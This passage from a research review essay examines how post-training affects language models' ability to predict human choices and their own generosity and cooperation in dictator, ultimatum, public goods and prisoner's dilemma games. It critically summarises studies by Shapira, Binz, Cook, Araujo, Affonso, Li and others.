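In repeated games, base models win more often with or without the filters, but the filters increase their lead. Base models win 380 to 100 without the filters, a ratio of 3.8 to 1, compared with 9.7 to 1 with them. The correlation filter has its largest effect in persuasion, where, among the pairs that pass the mass filter, it removes 13 of the 17 post-trained wins and only 3 of the 35 base wins.

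The reported p-values are also too small, because the test treats every comparison as independent even though many pairs share a developer and a few share a base model. The Qwen family supplies 32 of the 120 pairs. However, correcting for this dependence would probably not change the conclusion, because base models win most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

Even the better model in each pair predicts people's choices only moderately well, and just four pairs include a model with a correlation of 0.5 or more. The other model is often much worse. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B has a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the post-trained version has −0.27. The post-trained model therefore tended to give somewhat higher acceptance probabilities to offers that people tended to refuse, though the differences between its predictions may have been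 tiny. A uniform push toward accepting probably didn't cause the negative correlation, because it would leave the ranking of offers unchanged. The gap between base and post-trained models also grows with model size. In bargaining, the median gap rises from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

The main test used a different prompt format for each model. When Shapira and colleagues gave both models plain text, base models won 5.0 to 1. When they gave both the chat format, which the base models had never trained on, base models won 5.3 to 1. The difference in format may explain some of the original 9.7 to 1 ratio, but it doesn't explain why base models win.

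Changing the instructions made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across the ten wordings that gave enough usable data. When the wording told the model to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 to 3. Post-trained models therefore don't seem to lose merely because they take the prompt as a request for their own choice.

Base models need a rigid prompt, however. When the prompt ended with a looser cue such as "Answer:", the probability they assigned to the choice words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

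From the second round on, base models beat post-trained models at predicting people's choices by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, retaliation and reputation, which depend on earlier rounds and which raters might not approve of. But the transcript may also contain the participant's own earlier choices, and people may repeat themselves. Gumaan found that a small base model raises the probability of moves already in its transcript, and that DPO weakened this effect. A base model could therefore predict the choices of someone who habitually cooperates without having learned anything about retaliation.

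This explanation fits persuasion and the prisoner's dilemma better than bargaining. Accepting an offer ends the bargaining game, so the past decisions of anyone still playing are all rejections. Researchers could test how much repetition matters by comparing the base models with a simple rule that predicts each person will repeat their last choice. If the rule did nearly as well, the base models' advantage would be little evidence of strategic understanding.

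### One-shot games and lotteries

In the first round, post-trained models predict people better in all three *GLEE* games, but only the bargaining result is statistically clear. Chance could easily produce the margins in the remaining games, 39 to 33 and 30 to 23. The main evidence for a reversal therefore comes from the other two data sets.

One of them contains 2,416 one-shot games with two players and two options per player, and about 93,000 human decisions. Many people played the same game, so the correlation here is between a model's prediction and the share of people who chose an option. Post-trained models beat base models 57 to 14 overall and are ahead in all 12 types of game.

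This result has an unexplained inconsistency. The paper's appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices on these games, and all the values lie between −0.13 and 0.16. No pair of models would pass the 0.3 filter used for the repeated games, and differences between correlations so close to zero would mean little. Yet the main text reports a correlation of 0.62 between people's choices and Nash equilibrium, and an average of 0.41 between the post-trained models' predictions and equilibrium. It would be odd for predictions that correlate this much with equilibrium to have almost no correlation with people's choices. The table may contain an error, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the 57 to 14 result deserves less confidence than the results from repeated games.

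The lottery data don't have this issue. In each of 1,001 problems, about 30 people chose between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Post-trained models win 62 comparisons and base models win 28, with many correlations above 0.6.

Results differ sharply between model families. Across Qwen's 32 pairs, before filtering, the base model has the higher correlation in 21, the post-trained model in 8, and they tie to two decimals in 3. Post-training helps most where the base model is weak, as with Gemma 3 12B, where the correlation rises from 0.44 to 0.67. Where the base model's correlation is already above 0.7, post-training usually lowers it slightly. This pattern suggests that post-training helps weaker models understand and answer the problem, which it could do without teaching them any norm about how people should choose.

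The results are evidence against the simple explanation that post-training erases what a model knew about people. If it did, post-trained models would predict people's choices worse everywhere, and they do not.

### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues use "normative" in two senses. In game theory, it describes what a rational player would do, which in these games usually means playing a Nash equilibrium. In everyday use, it describes what people approve of, such as sharing fairly and keeping promises. They argue that raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, and cite a formula for how this reweights a base model's answers. However, their evidence for a normative shift is that post-trained models' predictions are closer to equilibrium. The average correlation with equilibrium is 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models, and the post-trained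 model is closer in 59 of 76 pairs.

Self-interest and kindness often lead to the same choice. In a harmony game, for example, the action that earns a player the most also benefits the other player. The two norms conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is to defect but a rater who values cooperation would approve of cooperating. A model whose training pushed it toward equilibrium play should predict less cooperation in that game, while a model that learned the raters' values should predict more.

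An average over 12 types of game doesn't distinguish these possibilities. A model could predict that everybody cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas and still be closer to equilibrium overall, if its predictions followed equilibrium in most other types. The win counts for separate types are also inconclusive. Post-trained models win 57 to 14 in prisoner's dilemmas and 59 to 12 in harmony games, so they do about equally well whether the norms conflict or agree. That would be surprising if they simply predicted that people would be nice. But a correlation ignores the average level, so a model could predict far too much cooperation in every dilemma and still rank the dilemmas correctly.

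Equilibrium is also a questionable standard for some of these games. About a third have more than one equilibrium in which players choose without randomizing, and for these the researchers used the equilibrium in which players randomize. In a two-player assurance game, for example, the safe option might pay 3 points and the joint project 4 if both join and nothing otherwise. A player is indifferent when the other joins with probability 3/4, so in the randomizing equilibrium each player joins 75% of the time. If the project pays 6 instead, that probability falls to 3/6, or 50%. In this equilibrium, people join less often when joining pays more, which is probably the opposite of what they do, so being closer to it isn't obviously a sign of rationality.

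The prompts that assigned a personality give a small hint about the raters' norm. Base models won 100 to 6 when both models in a pair were told that the participant wanted to maximize personal gain, 98 to 4 when they were told that the participant valued fairness, and 101 to 5 when they were told neither. If post-trained models failed because they expected people to be too fair, the first instruction should have helped them. The results are only weak evidence against this explanation, because base models received the same instruction and it may have pushed predictions too far toward selfishness.

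The data therefore support a shift toward equilibrium in one-shot games, subject to the reservation about the appendix, but they don't show that raters' approval of fairness caused the losses in repeated games. They also don't show that preference tuning caused either effect, because the post-trained models also went through SFT, the stage where most of the drop in cooperation occurred when Liu and colleagues had models play. A more direct test would compare the average cooperation that base and post-trained models predict in the prisoner's dilemmas with how often people actually cooperated. The existing predictions should be enough for this comparison.

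### GPT-4's forecasts of giving

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries. For each experiment, they told it to imagine 1,000 people in that country facing the decision and to estimate how many would make each choice. In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 42.4% of the money on average, but participants had given 30.6%. It overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 games.

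For 41 of these experiments, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full distributions of predicted and actual choices. GPT-4 overestimated full altruism, predicting that 21.6% of people would give everything away when only 8.5% did. It underestimated both selfishness and fairness, predicting that 22.3% would keep everything when 34.7% did, and that 15.7% would split evenly when 25.9% did.

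Other versions of the game gave similar results. When dictators could also take money from the recipient, people took more than they gave on average, but GPT-4 predicted a net gift. In another version, dictators had to give everything or nothing, and only the verb describing the choice varied. When the instructions described giving as "boosting" the recipient, 5% of people gave the money, and GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. When they described keeping the money as "stealing" it, 29% gave, and GPT-4 predicted 55%. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would increase giving the most, but its estimates were much too high for both verbs.

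In the dictator game, equilibrium play means giving nothing. GPT-4 overestimated how much people give, so its forecasts were too far from equilibrium. In one-shot games, the post-trained models studied by Shapira and colleagues were closer to equilibrium than base models. These findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different games and models, but they show why the term "normative" needs a definition.

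The comparison also depends on the human baseline. GPT-4's average of 42.4% almost matches the average gift in the six-country samples of Kovacs and colleagues. But GPT-4 didn't match the distribution of gifts there either, since about half of those participants split evenly and few gave everything. Capraro and colleagues found that forecasts were not significantly less accurate for experiments with students, so the choice of participants may not explain the error.

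They suggest RLHF as one possible cause and optimistic training text as another. Without access to GPT-4's base model, they couldn't test either explanation. Since GPT-4 dates from 2023, these numbers also don't show how current models forecast giving.

### Psychological experiments beyond games

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss extends beyond strategic games. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments, with 208,021 people and about 26 million responses. The tasks range from judging whether a string of letters is an English word to choosing between risky payments. Each transcript contains one person's whole session, so a model predicts each response after seeing all of that person's earlier ones.

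The study compares base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families. It scores each model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, averaged over responses. If a model lowers that probability from 50% to 40%, its score for the response gets worse by about 0.22. Unlike a correlation, this score penalizes predictions that are consistently too high or too low, as well as predictions that are too confident. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues divided the difference between the base and post-trained models' scores by the standard deviation, which gives Cohen's d, and then averaged d across experiments.

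The average loss was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added image processing. By the usual convention, even an effect of 0.2 is small, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers, and overconfidence alone could worsen their scores. To check this, Binz and colleagues took tasks with a fixed set of options and counted how often a model's most likely answer matched the person's. Overconfidence alone wouldn't change which answer is most likely, but post-trained models were less accurate on this measure too. The main test in their study used plain text for every model, and adding the chat format made instruction-tuned models' predictions worse. The results of both checks agree with those of the format controls in the repeated games.

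Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from text, and that reasoning training then overwrites these shortcuts by rewarding correct answers. The larger loss for reasoning models fits this idea but doesn't establish it. Their loss is only 0.03 larger than that of instruction-tuned models, and they usually go through SFT as well as reasoning RL. The test also scores an existing transcript, so a reasoning model can't write its usual chain of thought before each response.

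The loss varies by type of experiment and is smallest in economic games. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives the averages from the paper's chart as 0.18 for language experiments, 0.12 for reasoning tasks and 0.06 for economic games. The modest loss in economic games can be consistent with a win ratio of 9.7 to 1, because win counts don't measure margins and the two studies use different scores. The economic games in Psych-201 include two of the repeated games that Shapira and colleagues used, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, as well as their one-shot games. If post-training hurts prediction in the repeated games and helps in the one-shot games, averaging them would shrink the loss.

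In the Qwen family, the loss for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people's choices. Newer post-training seems to move these models further from human responses, though one developer's models aren't enough to tell whether this is a general trend.

Describing the participant didn't help either. When Binz and colleagues put details such as age, gender, nationality and education before the transcript, predictions changed by between −0.02 and 0.02. Training on human choices worked much better. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such experiments, improved predictions on new tasks by 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Additional training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people, and the usual training targets, which reward helpful or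 correct answers, are a more likely cause of the decline.

### What worse prediction implies about play

Shapira and colleagues distinguish predicting from playing, but their standard prompt is close to a request to play, because it gives the model the participant's role and leaves the decision blank. If a model played through the same prompt and answered immediately, it would choose with the same probabilities that the researchers read off. The weak correlations therefore mean that the model's immediate choices when playing would vary across situations differently from people's.

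The correlation between a model's probabilities and people's choices doesn't show whether the model would cooperate or accept offers more often than people, because a correlation leaves out the average. A model that predicts people badly could be more generous than they are, more selfish, or equally generous but on different occasions. The probabilities also don't show what a model does after writing out its reasoning. In one case in *The Memory Curse*, writing out its reasoning nearly ended Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation.

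A model that predicts people's choices well doesn't necessarily play like them. The predictions of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B have a correlation of 0.45 with people's bargaining decisions, among the highest in the study by Shapira and colleagues. But the same base model, which is the starting point of the Tülu 3 lineage, almost always contributed in the public goods game, whatever the return.

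## Chat models that give more than people

GPT-4 predicted that people would give away more money than they do, and chat models often give more than people when making the choice themselves. Studies of the dictator game report this high giving fairly consistently. In the ultimatum game, however, average offers range from under 10% to over two thirds of the pot depending on the model, and some models give away their own money far more freely than a user's. Researchers tend to suspect that RLHF causes the high giving, but none of the main studies compared a chat model with its own base model, so this is still a conjecture.

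The first reports are about models that are now several generations old. In 2023, Johnson and Obradovich had successive GPT-3 models play the dictator game. In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT's choices in several games with those of tens of thousands of people. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, cites both as studies in which models were at times more altruistic or cooperative than people.

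### Half of the money in the dictator game

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave four newer models some of the same games and compared their answers with Mei and colleagues' human data. They collected 100 valid answers from each model in each role. In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave significantly more than people did. GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 every time.

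GPT-4o's even split is more than the average gift in both the six-country samples and Engel's meta-analysis. An even split was also the most common choice in the six countries, so GPT-4o differs from people mainly in choosing it every time.

The three models' generosity varied by game. Only Qwen offered significantly more than people as the proposer in the ultimatum game. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. Qwen was therefore more generous than people in two games and less generous in a third.

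GPT-4o's choices as a responder are harder to explain by a preference for fairness. It was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs, whereas people usually require more. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes would share money as a dictator but refuse a $1 offer as a responder. GPT-4o both shares and accepts the $1, which looks more like deference to the other player, though a payoff-maximizer would also accept the dollar.

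Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test, which GPT-4o passed in every game. They repeatedly drew one choice by the model and one by a person, and compared how likely each was under the distribution of human choices. A model passes if its choice is at least as likely as the person's in more than half of the draws. A model that always gives a common human answer is therefore likely to pass, and the test cannot detect its lack of variation. People's choices have an average standard deviation of 0.231, compared with 0.054 for GPT-4o's and 0.030 for DeepSeek's.

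### Three patterns in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns:

- In "Spock mode", the model offers as little as possible and accepts almost anything.
- In "human mode", it offers something close to an even split and refuses low offers.
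- In "altruistic mode", it offers well over half.

The table gives each model's average offer and the lowest share it would accept, across all stakes and roles. People offer about 40% on average. The last column gives the share of the best possible payoff that a person playing against another person would forgo by following the model's advice.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted | Payoff forgone |
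|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | no separate estimate |

Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever behaves like its average, even though its averages make it look the most human. When it plays for itself against another AI for $10, its fitted offer is above 90%. When it advises a person in the same situation, the offer drops to about 20% in one of Araujo and Uhlig's regressions and to below 10% in a more flexible one.

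DeepSeek also switches between patterns, so the three patterns do not correspond to three types of model. According to the same regressions, it offers a human responder about half at every stake. When it advises a person who faces an AI, it recommends offering about 10%. When it plays for itself against another AI, it offers 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000. The share Gemma advises a person to offer an AI instead rises with the stake, from almost nothing at $10 to about 86% at $10,000.

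Larger sums lowered the average offer in four of the six models, by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 mini's average offer did not change with the stakes, and Gemma's rose. People's offers fell by less than 6 points over a far wider range of stakes, so most of these models are more sensitive to the stakes than people are.

The highest offers may not be altruistic. The models had to give reasons for their offers, and a large share of these reasons described rejection as the main danger. Mistral recommended that a person keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, arguing that this was most likely to yield a payoff above zero. This argument is selfish and overestimates how much is needed to avoid rejection, since half is usually enough. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason doesn't reliably show how a model reached its offer, so it isn't certain whether the offers were altruistic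 or selfish.

Forgone payoff also needs careful reading, because a proposer can forgo money by offering too much or too little. Araujo and Uhlig assume that all human responders accept 25% or more and refuse anything less, so a proposer with $100 can keep at most $75. Offering half earns $50 and forgoes a third of that maximum, while offering $5 earns nothing and forgoes all of it.

GPT-5 mini, the closest to textbook rationality, does so badly in the last column because its offers are too low for the assumed responders. DeepSeek's near-even splits lose much less. Araujo and Uhlig interpret the forgone payoffs as further evidence that training for politeness hurts performance. That could be true of Mistral, which gives too much, but GPT-5 mini and Gemma lose money by offering too little. The sharp cutoff also exaggerates their losses, since some people accept offers of 20%.

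### A model's own money and its user's money

In the dictator game, too, Llama 3.3 70B behaves differently when it plays than when it advises. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked models either to play the dictator, who divides the money, or to advise that player. Unusually, their version lets the recipient refuse the gift, in which case the dictator keeps everything, so a selfish player should still offer nothing. The table gives the offers implied by their regressions when the prompt doesn't ask for reasons.

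| Model | Advising the player | Playing, told in the first person | Playing, told in the third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Llama 4 Scout gives away almost half when it makes the decision itself, but it advises a person to give away almost nothing. The two Mistral Small models do much the same, although their offers also depend on whether the prompt is written in the first or third person. In the ultimatum game, four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models recommended lower offers to a person than they made themselves.

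A habit of serving the user can explain this, because an assistant that has learned to be helpful has a reason to protect the user's money and no obvious reason to protect its own. A general habit of kindness can't explain it, because the recipient is equally deserving in both cases. Preference tuning could teach a habit of serving the user, but so could SFT on examples of good advice, or pretraining on text in which financial advisers behave differently from people sharing money.

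The pattern has clear exceptions. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 recommend an even split, and Gemma advises a user to give an AI most of $10,000 in the ultimatum game. Still, a researcher who only asks models to play for themselves may overestimate how generous some of them would be with somebody else's money.

### What the Federal Reserve estimates measure

Cook and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model dislikes inequality. They adapted a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a dictator who offers a share p of the money values the outcome at

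(1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the money the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for ending up with more than the other player, and the third is a penalty for ending up with less. If the offer is below half, raising it by one percentage point costs the dictator one point and narrows the gap by two. The dictator gains from this if α is above 0.5. Without random variation, then, a dictator in this model gives either nothing or exactly half.

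Cook and colleagues report their estimates of α as logarithms. Converted back, they range from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Llama 4 Maverick's, which is 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero. Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human experiments that put α at about 0.42 and β at about 0.49, and they conclude that most of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people.

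However, the data don't support a comparison of sizes. The model includes a noise parameter λ to allow for random variation, and its predicted choices depend on α, β and λ only through two ratios, (2α − 1)/λ and (2β + 1)/λ. Setting α = 1.1, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 therefore predicts the same choices as α = 3.5, β = 2.5 and λ = 1. Dictator choices alone are not enough to distinguish a mild dislike of inequality with little noise from a strong dislike with a lot of noise.

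The choices show only whether α is above or below 0.5. A model with α above 0.5 prefers giving half to giving nothing, and most of these models do. Fehr and Schmidt use the two letters the other way round, and it isn't clear which human average belongs with which penalty, but both averages are below 0.5, so the comparison holds either way. An average below 0.5 doesn't mean that people give nothing, since individuals differ and many of them split evenly.

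### Cooperation across 25 models and 38 games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, coordination games, bargaining and ten cooperation games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Affonso replaced the names of the options with random letters and shuffled their order, so a preference for one label can't explain the results, though it might explain those of some base models that Liu and colleagues tested.

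The models score similarly on coordination, from 0.62 to 0.85, and on competitiveness, from 0.28 to 0.38. Their cooperation rates vary much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A ten-round game gives players more reason to cooperate, so 37% is probably too low a baseline.

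The two extremes also come from different experiments. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly small models that played against one another and against fixed strategies, with five trials per combination. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine larger models that played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each. One of these strategies was tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

Claude Opus 4.6's average depends heavily on its opponents. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after the opponent had defected. At those rates, an average of 71.5% requires opponents who cooperate about three quarters of the time. Against opponents who cooperate 30% of the time, the same behavior would average about 31%. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after the opponent had cooperated, so its low average depends much less on its opponents.

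The differences between developers shrink a little once the comparison is fair, but cooperation still ranges from 1.5% to 56.8% among the 16 models in the first experiment. The trends Affonso reports across successive small models also come from that experiment. Cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a reasoning model, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

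Affonso found that Anthropic's larger models cooperate about 30 points more than its small ones. But the small models were all in the first experiment and the large ones all in the second, so the gap could come from differences between the experiments rather than from model size.

The last round is a better test of generosity, because defecting earns more and nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. The Claude and Gemini models look alike before the last round, but only the Claude models still give up earnings when cooperating can no longer benefit them.

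However, people usually reach the final round with partners who have begun to defect, while the Claude models faced several strategies that never defect first. Affonso also notes that these models may simply fail to think ahead to the end of the game.

Cooperative models weren't especially soft bargainers. Models demanded shares of 32% to 51% in bargaining games, regardless of how much they cooperated. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, at or slightly above the human average, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. A model's generosity therefore depends on the game, much as it did for Qwen.

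### Half as a default answer

A model might give half because half is the obvious answer to a question about dividing money. Cook and colleagues ran a check called the pie game, in which one player divides the money into two accounts and the other picks one. The models split it almost evenly, which is the correct choice even for a selfish player. But a model that answered "half" to everything would also pass, so the check can't rule out this explanation.

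Better evidence comes from games in which nobody would naturally choose half. DeepSeek-V3 contributed exactly half of its endowment in every run of Wang and colleagues' public goods game, although neither a selfish player nor one who wants the most for the group would do so. The model also opened exactly 50 of 100 boxes in a game of risk, where opening the box with a hidden bomb wipes out the winnings. That choice is easier to justify, because opening k boxes earns k × (100 − k)/100 on average, which is highest at 50.

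The answer format also affects what models choose. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and role, though a stable preference for sharing shouldn't depend on whether the amounts are listed.

### Hypothetical money and famous experiments

No model in these studies could spend the money it kept. People give similar amounts in the dictator game whether the money is real or hypothetical, but a person asked to imagine $100 at least knows what it would buy. A model playing on its own behalf loses nothing by giving half away, and doing so may earn approval. This would be consistent with the difference between how models play and how they advise, since the user in the advice prompt can use the money.

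Researchers can't pay a model, so they have only tested the effect of describing a payment in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that removing the payment rule made no substantial difference in their tests of whether models choose consistently. They expect the same to hold elsewhere, but a model can be perfectly consistent while giving away money that has no value to it, so the finding may not extend to generosity.

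A more serious problem is that models may respond to a game they recognize instead of the one they are given, and their explanations provide some evidence of this. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, but here a refusal would have left Phi 4 with all the money. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but reached the opposite answer, reasoning that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing". Because both models seem to have been answering a question about the more famous ultimatum game, neither choice is a clean measure of how much the model cares about the recipient. The unusual rule about refusals probably encouraged the confusion.

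To hide the experiment, Cook and colleagues rewrote it as a currency trade. A trader can offer a position to a buyer at a discount p. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as before, but the offers moved toward zero, and in both Llama 4 models they fell to zero. Based on the models' written reasoning, Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise works at least partly by steering models away from the academic literature.

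But the disguise changes the social setting as well as the model's chance of recognizing the game. A discount for an institutional buyer isn't a gift to a stranger, and most people would probably refuse to give one too. People in dictator games also give less when the recipient seems more distant. The result therefore shows that the model's sharing depends on the social setting, as people's does, but it doesn't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of recognizing the game. A fairer test would keep the stranger and the gift but change the familiar wording and numbers.

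Based on the reasons the models gave, Araujo and Uhlig think copying from the literature plays little or no role in their results. But those reasons contain a good deal of game theory, some of it wrong. For instance, some models claimed that giving away most of the money is a Nash equilibrium. Models probably recognize the ultimatum game without reliably remembering how people play it.

### How far personas and model families move the result

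Ma's dictator-game study varied the prompt more than the other studies did. Ten models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families, each played 10,000 times. Every trial gave the model a random persona with an age, income, occupation and personality type. The prompt also varied the amount of money, whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it.

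Most models gave either nothing or half. People do this too, but less often. In Engel's meta-analysis, which Ma uses as the human baseline, 36% of participants gave nothing and 17% gave half. Models differed a lot in which of the two amounts they gave more often, even between sizes of the same family, and there was no steady trend from small to large.

Ma then tested how 14 features of the prompt affected giving. Human studies agree on the direction of the effect for 12 of them. Llama 3.1 405B matched that direction on ten and GPT-4o on only two. The social setting had the most consistent effect. Most models gave more to someone they would meet afterwards and less when the rules allowed taking. The amount of money had opposite effects in different models.

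These comparisons are weakened by Ma's decision to keep only trials in which the model calculated both players' payoffs correctly, which were 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Payoffs are easy to calculate when the model gives nothing or half, so this filter may have removed some gifts of less round amounts, particularly from the weaker models.

Personas had little effect on the offers of most models that Cook and colleagues tested. They used 60 fictional profiles and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models. Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona and more with one. The other models mostly kept to their usual offer and changed only the explanation. For example, a model playing an accountant defended a 45% gift in an accountant's terms.

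Wang and colleagues found that personas had a larger influence, significantly changing 36% of the choices tested. Occupation mattered more than age or gender. Personas can therefore change how much a model gives, but they can't be the general cause of high giving, because GPT-4o gave $50 every time without a persona.

### Whether RLHF explains the generosity

The claim that RLHF makes chat models more generous rests mostly on plausibility. Raters probably reward fairness, as Shapira and colleagues argued, and the models' explanations often cite it. Phi 4's explanation also included the risk that a low offer might "provoke negative feelings". Araujo and Uhlig think RLHF probably causes offers above half. Affonso attributes the models' differences in cooperation to each developer's alignment methods, and their similarities in competitive games to shared pretraining data.

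None of these studies can test that division of labor. Besides a method of preference tuning, a developer's models share pretraining data, SFT examples and sometimes architecture, any of which could make them behave similarly. Phi 4, which Cook and colleagues describe as the base model of its family, is a chat model that has already had post-training.

The results also show that training on human preferences does not make every model generous. GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 are finished chat models, like the Llama models, but they offer far less. OpenAI's and Google's small models moved in opposite directions over successive generations. If preference tuning is responsible for the generous offers, its effect must depend on what the raters rewarded and on the role the prompt gives the model.

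The base models might also give half without any post-training. The even split is common in human data and probably more common still in writing about how to divide things, so a base model may favor it before RLHF. This needs checking because several base models in Liu and colleagues' lineages cooperated more than their post-trained versions did.

Affonso cites a study by Cheung and colleagues that compared fine-tuned models with base models on moral dilemmas and found that fine-tuning strengthened biases such as a preference for doing nothing. The dilemmas didn't involve dividing money. The same comparison in the dictator game, with the model both playing and advising, would show whether preference tuning makes a model more generous or only makes it more careful with its user's money than with its own.

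## Reasoning models that share and contribute less

Chat models often give more than people, but models trained to reason at length before answering often give less than chat models from the same company. In two simple one-shot games, the early reasoning models from OpenAI and Google rarely cooperated, while the companies' chat models almost always did. Reasoning training may not be the cause, because the paired models differ in other ways too and some newer reasoning models cooperate readily.

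### Making GPT-4o reason before it chooses

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tests GPT-4o, a chat model that normally answers right away, in a one-shot public goods game with three other players. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts all of them into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among the four. A contributor gets back 50 of the 100 points, and each of the other three players gains 50. A player therefore earns 50 more by keeping the points, whatever the others do.

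When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. In the chain-of-thought test, it had to write a set number of reasoning steps first. With five or six steps, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the model contributed 33% of the time. In a separate test, Li and Shirado let GPT-4o answer, then told it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. This lowered contributions by 57.7%, to around 40%.

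Some of this decline could come from instability in the model's answers. GPT-4o started at 96%, so almost any change of answer lowered its cooperation rate. But a model choosing at random would contribute half of the time, and 33% is clearly below that.

One of the chains is a better clue. In it, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and ended with a step about uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. GPT-4o added the goal of pursuing its own interest while breaking the question into steps, as the prompt didn't ask for it.

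Li and Shirado took the phrase "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from a study by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Researchers still dispute whether this means people cooperate intuitively, so the similarity to GPT-4o may not reflect a shared mechanism.

### Four pairs of models in three cooperation games

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, running 100 trials per model in each game. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double. If both players give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, that player ends with nothing and the other gets 300. The public goods game is the same as before.

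| Pair (without / with reasoning) | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6% / 42.0% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3% / 29.7% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8% / 27.6% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41.0% / 32.1% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

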